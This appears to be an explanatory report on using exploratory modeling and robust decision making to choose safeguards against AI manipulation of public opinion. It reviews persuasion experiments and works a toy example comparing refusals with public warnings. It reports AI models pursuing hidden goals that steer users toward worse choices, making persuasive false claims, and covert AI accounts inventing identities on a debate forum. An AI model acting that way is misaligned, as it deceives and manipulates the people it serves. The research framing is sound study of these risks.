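# Exploratory modeling and robust decision making for the risk of AI influence

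## What is deep uncertainty, and why does AI influence involve it?

Exploratory modeling and robust decision making are methods for choosing a policy when nobody can forecast its results with confidence. Exploratory modeling means running a simulation under many different assumptions to see what follows, without treating any run as a forecast. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, developed robust decision making (RDM), in which analysts test policies against many such runs, find where the policies fail and revise them. Planners have used these and related methods mainly for problems such as climate adaptation and water supply. AI influence, the power of AI systems to change what people believe and do, is a newer candidate for them.

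A company about to release a chatbot has to decide how to guard against harmful manipulation, and a regulator has to decide what to require of the company. This kind of manipulation exploits people's emotional or cognitive weaknesses to change their beliefs or behavior in ways that harm them. Both the company and the regulator choose among safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or showing users a warning. Either may also set a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it requires further safeguards. For example, it might require extra monitoring before release for any model that shifts opinions in tests by more than a set amount.

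Strict safeguards against manipulation can also block useful persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could talk people both into and out of conspiracy theories. A model that refused to persuade anyone of anything would not debunk these theories either. How strict the safeguards should be depends on how much harm manipulation would do, and the company must choose its safeguards before anyone knows how much that is.

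### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for the part of the unknown that people can calculate and "uncertainty" for the rest, as Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel recount in *Deep Uncertainty*. Roulette involves risk, because the player knows every slot on the wheel and the odds of each.

Calculation of this kind needs several ingredients, which Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, lays out. The decision-maker draws up a table with a row for each available act *a* and a column for each state *s* that the world might turn out to be in. Each cell holds a consequence, *c(a, s)*. The decision-maker then gives every state a probability *p* and every consequence a value *u*, and picks the act with the highest expected utility:

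EU(*a*) = Σₛ *p(s)* · *u(c(a, s))*

For a developer, one act might be "train the model to refuse political persuasion", and one state might be "foreign governments adopt chatbots for propaganda on a large scale". The cell where they meet would hold the number of votes changed as a result.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the driving forces relate to one another (*c* in the formula), what probabilities to attach to the key variables (*p*), or how to value the outcomes (*u*). Helgeson's looser definition also covers doubt about which actions are available (the rows of the table).

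The trouble with *u* is easy to overlook in the case of AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny, and notes that people often conflate the two. Two regulators could agree on how many votes a chatbot changed and still disagree on how many of those changes were harmful.

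Walker and colleagues divide uncertainty into five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The examples for levels 3 and 5 are theirs, and the other examples apply the scale to AI influence.

| Level | What the decision-maker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear enough future, with small errors in the numbers | Next week's traffic on an established chatbot |
| 2 | Possible futures and their probabilities | The average change of opinion after one conversation, with a margin of error |
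| 3 | Possible futures in order of likelihood, without probabilities | Three projections of demand for air travel, one for each assumed rate of economic growth |
| 4 | Plausible futures that nobody can rank, or on whose ranking the parties disagree | The number of voters whom manipulative chatbots will reach in an election five years ahead |
| 5 | Only that something important is unknown | The chain of events that followed the American mortgage crisis of 2007 |

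Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. Simulation helps mostly at level 4, because analysts can only simulate possibilities that somebody has thought of. More research does not necessarily move a problem to a lower level. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge of a complex process can expose uncertainties that people had missed or understated.

### The chain from a persuasive model to social harm

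Several things have to happen before an AI model's influence harms a society. The model must be able to persuade, somebody must use it to manipulate, and its messages must reach people. Those people's beliefs must change, and the change must last long enough to matter. The new beliefs may then spread to people who never talked to the model. Finally, people must behave differently, for instance when they vote or decide whether to get vaccinated.

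Capability and change of belief are the best-measured links, because experimenters can randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. The capability to manipulate is harder to measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that more manipulation attempts by a model do not always mean larger effects on participants, and that the risk varies by domain of use and region.

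Much less is known about how people use AI for persuasion in practice. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns that experiment with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion in real-world use, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This lack of evidence could mean that few people are trying, that their attempts fail, or that they are succeeding unnoticed.

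The sharpest dispute is over whether persuasive chatbots would reach voters outside experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step account of persuasion from political science, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. When Chen and colleagues added the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also warns that practical constraints may shrink the effects seen under controlled conditions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) goes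 further and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's study is good evidence about chatbots that slip arguments into everyday use, but it doesn't show what happens when a campaign texts voters first. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as exposure becomes easier to arrange.

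There is some data on how long the effects of AI influence persist, but hardly any on how they spread. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of the initial effect remained after five weeks, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much smaller but still detectable effect after five to ten months. On spread, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, and found that conversations promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts, while debunking conversations had a large one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study did not test whether other people would read the posts and pass them on.

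Uncertainties about each step multiply, as a rough calculation shows. In a country of 50 million adults, a campaign might reach between 0.1% and 10% of them (both figures are invented). Kalla's experiment found that opinion changed by 1 percentage point after eight weeks of stealth and by 21 points after one overt conversation. Between 20% and 57% of the change might last until it matters; the lower figure is a guess, and the upper is the five-week result of Chen and colleagues. With these ranges, the number of people with a lasting change of view runs from 100 to about 600,000. Better survey experiments could narrow the factor of 21 in opinion change, but the factor of 100 in reach depends on what campaigns, platforms and voters decide to do.

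Even this sum assumes that the links form a single chain that ends in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. In its experiments, AI models substantially increased the signing of real petitions, but across 15 experimental conditions the effect on signing had almost no correlation with the effect on support for the petition (r = 0.05). Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A manipulator might therefore raise turnout on one side without changing anyone's mind. The participants were paid and signing takes little effort, so the result may not carry over to more consequential actions. Still, the research uncovered a new doubt, which concerns the structure of the model more than the numbers in it. This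 kind of doubt is called structural uncertainty.

### Harm with no single point to block

A state can prevent many poisonings by controlling the sale of poison, but mass manipulation has no comparable step at which to stop it. It consists of a great many conversations, each of which influences one person slightly and may look like honest advocacy. The harm is visible only in the total, and preventing any one conversation changes almost nothing.

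Developers and platforms can intervene at several points, but manipulators can get around each intervention. One intervention is for a model to refuse when someone tries to use it for manipulation. Costello and colleagues report that one powerful model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A manipulator it refuses can try a model without that safeguard, and the larger the share of blocked manipulators who do so, here called displacement, the less the refusal achieves. Costello and colleagues also found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This works only where the manipulator does not control the instructions, and a selection of true facts can still mislead.

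Other safeguards aim to reduce how much people's beliefs change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that participants read before talking to a persuasive model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Given the petition results, measures that protect people's opinions may or may not protect their actions. The value of any such measure also depends on the rest of the chain. A warning that halves the change of belief prevents a great deal of influence if the campaign reaches millions of people, but almost none if it reaches a few hundred.

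Regulators therefore have to judge a safeguard by its effect on the whole system. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on, among other things, society as a whole. Under deep uncertainty, it is hard to determine which effects are reasonably foreseeable. The paper recommends that regulators be able to act early, that rules respond quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds suit complex systems.

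### Two ways to use a model

An agent-based model suits this kind of problem. It simulates many individuals who follow rules and affect one another. A modeler might create 1,000 artificial people, give each a belief and some neighbors, and write a rule for how a conversation changes a person's belief. The computer then applies the rule to everyone repeatedly, and the modeler observes how beliefs change across the population.

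How far a belief spreads depends heavily on the rule by which people adopt it. Suppose the 1,000 people stand in a circle and a chatbot convinces one of them. If people adopt the belief as soon as one of their two neighbors holds it, everyone holds it after 500 rounds. If they wait until both neighbors hold it, it never spreads beyond the first person. Both rules are crude, but the modeler couldn't find out which is nearer the truth by measuring how persuasive the chatbot is.

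The standard answer in this field to what anyone can learn from such a model goes back to *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a note for the US Army. It became better known through a paper published the following year, RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). Steven Bankes begins with a parable in which the American military chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes everything. The simulation grows to several million lines of code, and nobody can check it or explain its results. It eventually fails because of its size, and work on its successor starts at once.

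Bankes blames a confusion between two uses of models. In predictive use, the modeler builds one model, checks its output against experiment, and then trusts it in cases where experiment is too costly. This has worked very well for digital wind tunnels, but it fails where nobody can run the experiment. Nobody can stage a third world war several times to check a simulation, or hold the same election twice, once with manipulative chatbots and once without. Experiments on persuasion do test single links in the causal chain, but Bankes argues that checking the parts of a model reduces its uncertainty and still leaves it unfit for detailed prediction.

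In exploratory modeling, each run of a model shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were correct. The modeler tries many sets and looks for a conclusion that holds across them, or for cases that would overturn it. Suppose the benefits of a warning to users outweigh its drawbacks even in runs where chatbots persuade weakly and reach few people, and those benefits only grow as chatbots persuade better and reach more. Then nobody needs to settle how persuasive chatbots are before adopting the warning. Bankes calls this reasoning *a fortiori* and insists that the product of the exercise is the argument, with the computer's output at most one step in it.

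A decade later, Lempert and colleagues, including Bankes, turned this into a method for long-range policy. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. Some did rather well, but no reader in 1893 could have known which ones would. Lempert and colleagues therefore propose keeping a large, varied ensemble of futures and looking for actions that do reasonably well across it compared with the alternatives. They tried this on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, using computing power that earlier planners had lacked.

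AI safeguards have a horizon of years rather than a century, but the approach still applies because it is meant for problems where people don't agree on the probabilities, however near or distant the outcome. In RDM, a "world" is a complete set of assumptions. A regulator would look for a safeguard that works tolerably well both in worlds where chatbots reach a few thousand voters and in worlds where they reach millions, and could start before experts agree on which is more likely.

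## What do experiments show about AI persuasion, and what do they leave unknown?

An analyst simulating AI influence needs numbers for each link between a persuasive model and social harm, and experiments supply some of them. In one of the most useful experiments, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups and followed them through eight weeks of chatbot use. The first group used a chatbot that argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

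That one conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 from the eight weeks of stealth. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes differ. A shift of 0.36 would move someone with an exactly average view past roughly 14% of the population, and a shift of 0.034 past about 1%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the changes were equivalent to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 for the stealth.

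The stealth figure could be low because economic policy seldom comes up in everyday chatbot use, or because an argument slipped into a conversation about it does little to persuade. Either way, a manipulator promoting only that policy gains little. For other topics, it matters which explanation is right, since people who ask a chatbot about their health every day would give it far more chances to slip in an argument.

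### What one open conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard because the best of them could win up to £1,000.

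| Persuader | Shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human message length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

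The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Limiting the length and speed of replies, a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting false claims, removed about 4 of the AI's 14 points, but it would also frustrate people who want long answers quickly.

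In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real giving.

Chatbots can also change how people see candidates in a real election. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American part had more than 2,000 participants. According to AEI, an American think tank, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. The shift averaged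 ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

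In an earlier pooled analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardized difference of 0.02, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). But seven of the twelve comparisons used one-off written messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. Hölbling and colleagues could attribute about 82% of the variation between studies to model, format and topic together, though with only twelve data points some of that fit may be due to chance. Their average probably describes an earlier generation of AI and is weak evidence about current models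 in live conversation.

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, and a 2025 study of campaign costs by Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that 57% remained after five weeks. When the AI Security Institute's team contacted its participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. Some changes may last longer: Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

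Warnings and disclosures can weaken the initial persuasive effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* showed participants either a general warning or nothing before a conversation of at least three exchanges, and in one study a third group also learned the model's specific motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested disclosure on 1,500 people in the UK in July 2026, in conversations framed as outreach from a campaign. Both experiments paid people to take part, whereas ordinary users can easily ignore a warning or a campaign text, so the results may overstate the effects of both the safeguards and the chatbots.

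### What changes when the AI has a hidden goal

Google DeepMind, which tracks manipulation as a capability in its safety framework, ran nine studies for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated their view on a topic, learned more about it and stated their view again. A third of them learned from one-sided information cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a covert goal, and the rest talked to the same model with added instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model tried to steer the division. They could then stake a bonus on their choice.

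On public policy, the conversations changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the instructions to manipulate had no measurable additional effect. In finance, those instructions did make people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned toward. On health, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs when it had no instructions to manipulate, and better than the cards at reversing beliefs when it did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. Results also differed between countries on every measure in every domain. A simulation of vaccine refusal in India therefore can't use numbers from an experiment on British tax policy.

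The studies measured whether people changed their minds but did not separate the effect of manipulative tactics from that of ordinary argument. They are therefore better evidence of what a model with a covert goal can achieve than of the effect of manipulation alone.

An AI's hidden goal may influence people far more when they want advice on a decision. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold. If one person in five would have chosen it anyway, between 56% and 67% would choose it after such advice. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The tiny stealth effect in Kalla's experiment is hard to reconcile with this result unless the setting matters a great deal. Sabour's participants had a choice to make, whereas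 Kalla's had no particular reason to reconsider an economic policy.

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans and found that a later correction undid the effect of a conversation in which a chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory. However, participants in those conversations rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory. People misled in this way may therefore see no reason to look for a correction.

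### The case that experiments overstate the danger

Researchers pay participants to stay in a conversation, which campaigns generally cannot do. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The AI Security Institute's team also concedes that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is difficult to get outside a paid survey.

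CBS News reports that AI texting agents in the 2026 American midterm elections can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so labor no longer limits a campaign, but the number of replies does. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got an answer from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would hear back from about 17,000. If every reply produced the full 21-point effect of Kalla's overt conversation, about 3,600 of them would change their view. If between 14% and 57% of that change lasted, 500 to 2,000 people would keep their new view, which even on these generous assumptions would matter only in a very close race.

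Voters don't often ask chatbots for political guidance. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In two collections of chatbot queries, between 5% and 18% concerned politics, and most of those were requests for facts, such as the election date, rather than for a judgment about whom to support.

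Tadepalli also makes two arguments from the results of real campaigns. The first is that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans lost heavily and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The second is that foreign operations did no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns break out to real audiences, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

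The election argument has three weaknesses. The failure of AI-generated advertisements is poor evidence about the effect of conversations with AI. An effect of half a point would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error. And any persuasion early in the campaign would already have shown up in the polls. The reply rate is better evidence because it measures the step that laboratory experiments skip.

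### The case that field results miss the main routes

People who worry more about AI influence can accept all of these figures and reply that they concern the wrong kind of contact. Most of the figures describe a campaign or a chatbot that brings up politics with somebody who didn't ask, whereas a companion, an adviser or an apparently human stranger on a forum already has the person's attention.

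Companion chatbots are the least studied of these. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as selective presentation of facts, can add up to significant influence. It also cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that users rated conversations that risked leading them toward false beliefs or actions against their own values higher than those with a baseline helpful assistant. If so, people may not stop using a manipulative chatbot. The claim that nudges add up fits poorly with Kalla's result, the most direct test of it so far. But Kalla tested a general-purpose chatbot on one economic policy, and a user's attachment to a companion might change the outcome.

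Another gap is the evidence on AI agents that give advice or make purchases for people. Sabour's experiment suggests that an agent with a hidden goal could do real harm without anyone having to sit through a persuasive chat, because users start the conversation to get something done. But this evidence also comes from an experiment, and it concerns single choices between options, so it doesn't show that an adviser could change someone's politics.

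In at least one field test of covert accounts, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, between November 2024 and March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Linch reports that they reached the 98th percentile of the forum's real users at changing minds, whereas the same model scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments. Some accounts invented identities, including that of a rape victim. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what AI does when nobody holds it to ethical rules. However, the forum's users are unusually easy to persuade because they come to have their views challenged.

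Propaganda may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Jackson interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. An experiment that measures agreement before and after a chat would miss this kind of influence. The interview also covers a network of 200,000 accounts that the platform X removed. The number of accounts reflects the effort behind the network but doesn't measure how well it worked.

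Some operations replied to their own posts, but manipulators can also reach existing audiences through news outlets and chatbots. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Linvill as saying that legitimate outlets did publish such stories. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about elections. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The 8% of adults who ask chatbots about elections amount to some 20 million Americans,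 and they read the answers because they asked for them.

None of these cases includes a measurement of its effect on opinion or votes. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who use Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, but treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Linch gives more weight to the weak signs of real-world influence than to the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

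The field evidence makes it unlikely, for now, that chatbots could convert large numbers of uninterested voters through conversation. We can infer much less from it about advisers, companions and planted sources, which users consult willingly. An eight-week experiment like Kalla's, run on a companion app or a shopping assistant, would do more to settle the dispute than another contest between AI and human debaters.

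### How wide the ranges are

A simulation can try many values within a range, but the range must include every plausible value. For some quantities, the evidence rules out few values.

The low estimate of reach is for a campaign that texts every adult, and it counts only those who stay in the conversation for an hour. The high estimate is for a manipulator who has slanted every chatbot answer about an election. Neither estimate includes the audience of covert accounts on social media, which could be larger.

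Almost nothing is known about spread, the number of people each believer goes on to convince. The mock social media posts in Costello and colleagues' study suggest that this number is low for conspiracy theories. The Clemson researchers tracked false stories as they traveled, but we can't tell from how far a story travels how many people each believer convinces.

No experiment has measured displacement, meaning how many manipulators would switch to another model if one blocked them. They would have alternatives, since *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, found gaps in the safeguards of leading models.

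| Quantity | Range the evidence allows | How firm the range is |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | 4 to 14 points on a 100-point scale for an open conversation, or 21 percentage points on one yes-or-no question; about 1 percentage point for eight weeks of stealth | Firm for paid participants on the topics tested; weak for companions and for most other topics |
| Reach | 0.2% to 8% of adults | Weak: one campaign's reply rate and one survey, both from the same election |
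| Persistence | 36% to 57% of the effect after about a month; 3% to 26% after about ten months | Fairly firm for a single conversation; little data on repeated ones |
| Spread (further people convinced by each person convinced) | From zero upward, with no measured limit | Very weak: mock posts and case studies only |
| Displacement | 0% to 100% of blocked manipulators | No measurements |

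## How does robust decision making compare safeguards without a forecast?

With ranges this wide, an analyst who needed a forecast before recommending a safeguard would have to make one up. RDM avoids this by starting with a proposed policy, which analysts then test and revise by running the model thousands or even millions of times. In *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, Lempert (2021) calls the usual approach "predict then act," in which analysts agree on what the future will be like, choose the best decision for it, and then check how much that decision depends on the forecast.

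### Framing the decision

The cycle begins with a list of everything that matters to the decision, which analysts sort into four groups known as XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which the decision-maker can neither control nor forecast. L stands for levers. R stands for the relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to outcomes, usually represented by a computer model. M stands for the measures people use to judge those outcomes.

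The table below fills in the four groups for a small, invented example about chatbots that manipulate political opinion. Only two of its numbers, the effects of 1 and 21 percentage points, come from Kalla's experiment comparing stealthy and open persuasion.

| Group | In the example |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Reach, the share of adults who have manipulative conversations: 5%, 20% or 40% |
| | Effect, the average change of opinion among those adults: 1, 7 or 21 percentage points |
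| | Displacement, the share of blocked manipulators who switch to another model: 10%, 50% or 90% |
| L: levers | Model refusals; public defence, meaning warnings and training for citizens |
| R: relationships | Net shift in opinion = reach × effect × multiplier |
| M: measures | The net shift across all adults, in percentage points; a policy fails if it exceeds 1 point |

The multiplier is the fraction of the influence that remains with a safeguard in place. It is 1 with no safeguard and 0.5 for public defence, on the assumption that warnings and training halve the influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a warning of this kind, but the 0.5 is a guess.

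The multiplier for refusals depends on displacement, *d*, the share of refused people who switch to another model. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the people who try to use it for manipulation. If half of them switch, then 45% of all manipulators give up, 45% carry on elsewhere and 10% were never refused, which leaves 55% of the influence. The general formula is 1 − 0.9(1 − *d*), which gives 0.19, 0.55 and 0.91 when *d* is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It assumes that the substitute model persuades equally well, which is plausible for now. Costello and colleagues found that several leading models, unlike GPT-5.2, promoted conspiracy theories despite their standard safeguards.

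An item's place in the table can depend on who is deciding. Displacement is an uncertainty for a single company, which does not control what other developers allow. A regulator with power over all the developers in its market could reduce displacement, and might list a rule binding them all as one of its levers.

Filling in the table can also show what a dispute is about. RAND's 2003 study of sustainable development began with two camps, one convinced that growth would ruin the environment and the other that human ingenuity would remove any limit. Much of their disagreement was about whether pollution per unit of economic output would fall faster than output grew, which the analysts could enter in the table as an uncertainty. The camps also valued different things, so the study used four measures of success, which differed in whether they covered only rich countries or the whole world and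 whether they included the environment. A study of persuasion might likewise need one measure that counts every change of opinion and another that counts only changes toward false beliefs.

### Choosing the worlds

Three uncertainties with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and each combination is a world. The analyst can run all 27, but running every world stops being practical as the list of uncertainties grows. Ten uncertainties with three values each give 59,049 worlds, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

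Analysts therefore usually take a sample, often by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw five worlds, the analyst cuts each range into five equal slices and picks one value at random from each slice. If reach runs from 0% to 40%, the picks might be 3%, 13%, 22%, 27% and 37%. The analyst then shuffles the lists of picks for reach, effect and displacement, and combines the first value in each list into one world, the second values into another, and so on. One world might have a reach of 3%, an effect of 14 points and a displacement of 47%. The sample includes exactly one value from every slice of each range, whereas five random draws could all land at the low end of reach.

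The method spreads values evenly along each range but can miss some combinations. Suppose the dangerous worlds are those in the top fifth of all three ranges. A sample of five has only a 4% chance of including one, while a sample of 1,000 should include about eight. The even spread is meant to cover each range and doesn't imply that all values are equally likely.

It is harder to choose where each range should end. The RAND study treats a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. Some limit is necessary because an ensemble of every conceivable future would contain a disaster for every policy and give no reason to prefer any of them. In the example, the evidence on reach from the 2026 American elections runs from 0.2% to 8%, so reaches of 20% and 40% are well above anything researchers have observed. They represent a future in which far more people turn to chatbots for political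 advice. A regulator writing rules for next year might reasonably leave them out, but no available evidence would exclude them for an election five years away.

Analysts can treat structural uncertainty the same way. If two theories differ on how beliefs spread, analysts can add the choice of theory to the list of uncertainties and simulate both.

### Running every policy in every world

The analyst now runs each policy in each world. With three initial policies (no safeguard, refusals, and public defence) and 27 worlds, that makes 81 runs. Without a safeguard, displacement makes no difference, so nine figures describe all 27 worlds:

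| Reach | Effect of 1 point | Effect of 7 points | Effect of 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 2.80 | 8.40 |

Five of the nine figures exceed the 1-point limit. Each figure covers three worlds, one for each value of displacement, so the option of no safeguard fails in 15 of the 27 worlds. In a country of 50 million adults, a 1-point shift means 500,000 people change sides. In the worst world, 4.2 million do.

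The safeguards matter only in those 15 worlds, because the other 12 are within the limit without them. The next table shows the shift that remains in the 15 worlds.

| Shift without a safeguard | Refusals, 10% displacement | Refusals, 50% displacement | Refusals, 90% displacement | Public defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 2.80 | 0.53 | 1.54 | 2.55 | 1.40 |
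| 4.20 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 3.82 | 2.10 |
| 8.40 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 7.64 | 4.20 |

Refusals fail in 8 of the 27 worlds, where their figures exceed the limit of 1 point. Public defence fails in 9, because it exceeds the limit in the bottom three rows at every level of displacement.

Anyone could do these sums by hand, but a realistic study soon becomes too complex to work through unaided. The RAND study cites research by Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually contain no more than three key variables and six steps. The example already has three variables, and it leaves out how long a change of opinion lasts and how far it spreads.

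### Revising the policy and running it again

Each safeguard alone still fails in many worlds, so an obvious next step for the analyst is to combine refusals with public defence. If the two work independently, their combined multiplier is the product of the two, and every figure in the refusal columns above falls by half. The combined policy then fails only in the 5 worlds where refusals alone leave more than 2 points.

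| Policy | Worlds in which it fails, of 27 |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 15 |
| Public defence | 9 |
| Refusals | 8 |
| Both | 5 |

The analyst might next try an adaptive policy, which changes as evidence comes in. Such policies are central to RDM because they let a decision-maker act now without committing to one view of the future. Suppose the regulator starts with public defence alone and requires refusals only if surveys show that reach has risen to 20%. At a reach of 5%, public defence keeps the shift at about half a point or less. At higher reach, this policy is the same as the combined one. It therefore fails in the same 5 worlds but spares users the refusals in the 9 worlds where reach stays low. But the policy works only if the regulator detects the rise in time, and covert manipulation is hard to count.

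Analysts test each revised policy the same way, perhaps with new worlds added. The RAND study describes this step as an attempt to refute the policy. The longer the computer searches without finding a plausible future in which the policy does badly, the stronger the case for the policy. Here the search immediately finds five worlds in which the combined policy fails. Analysts use scenario discovery to learn what those five have in common.

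### What the counts depend on

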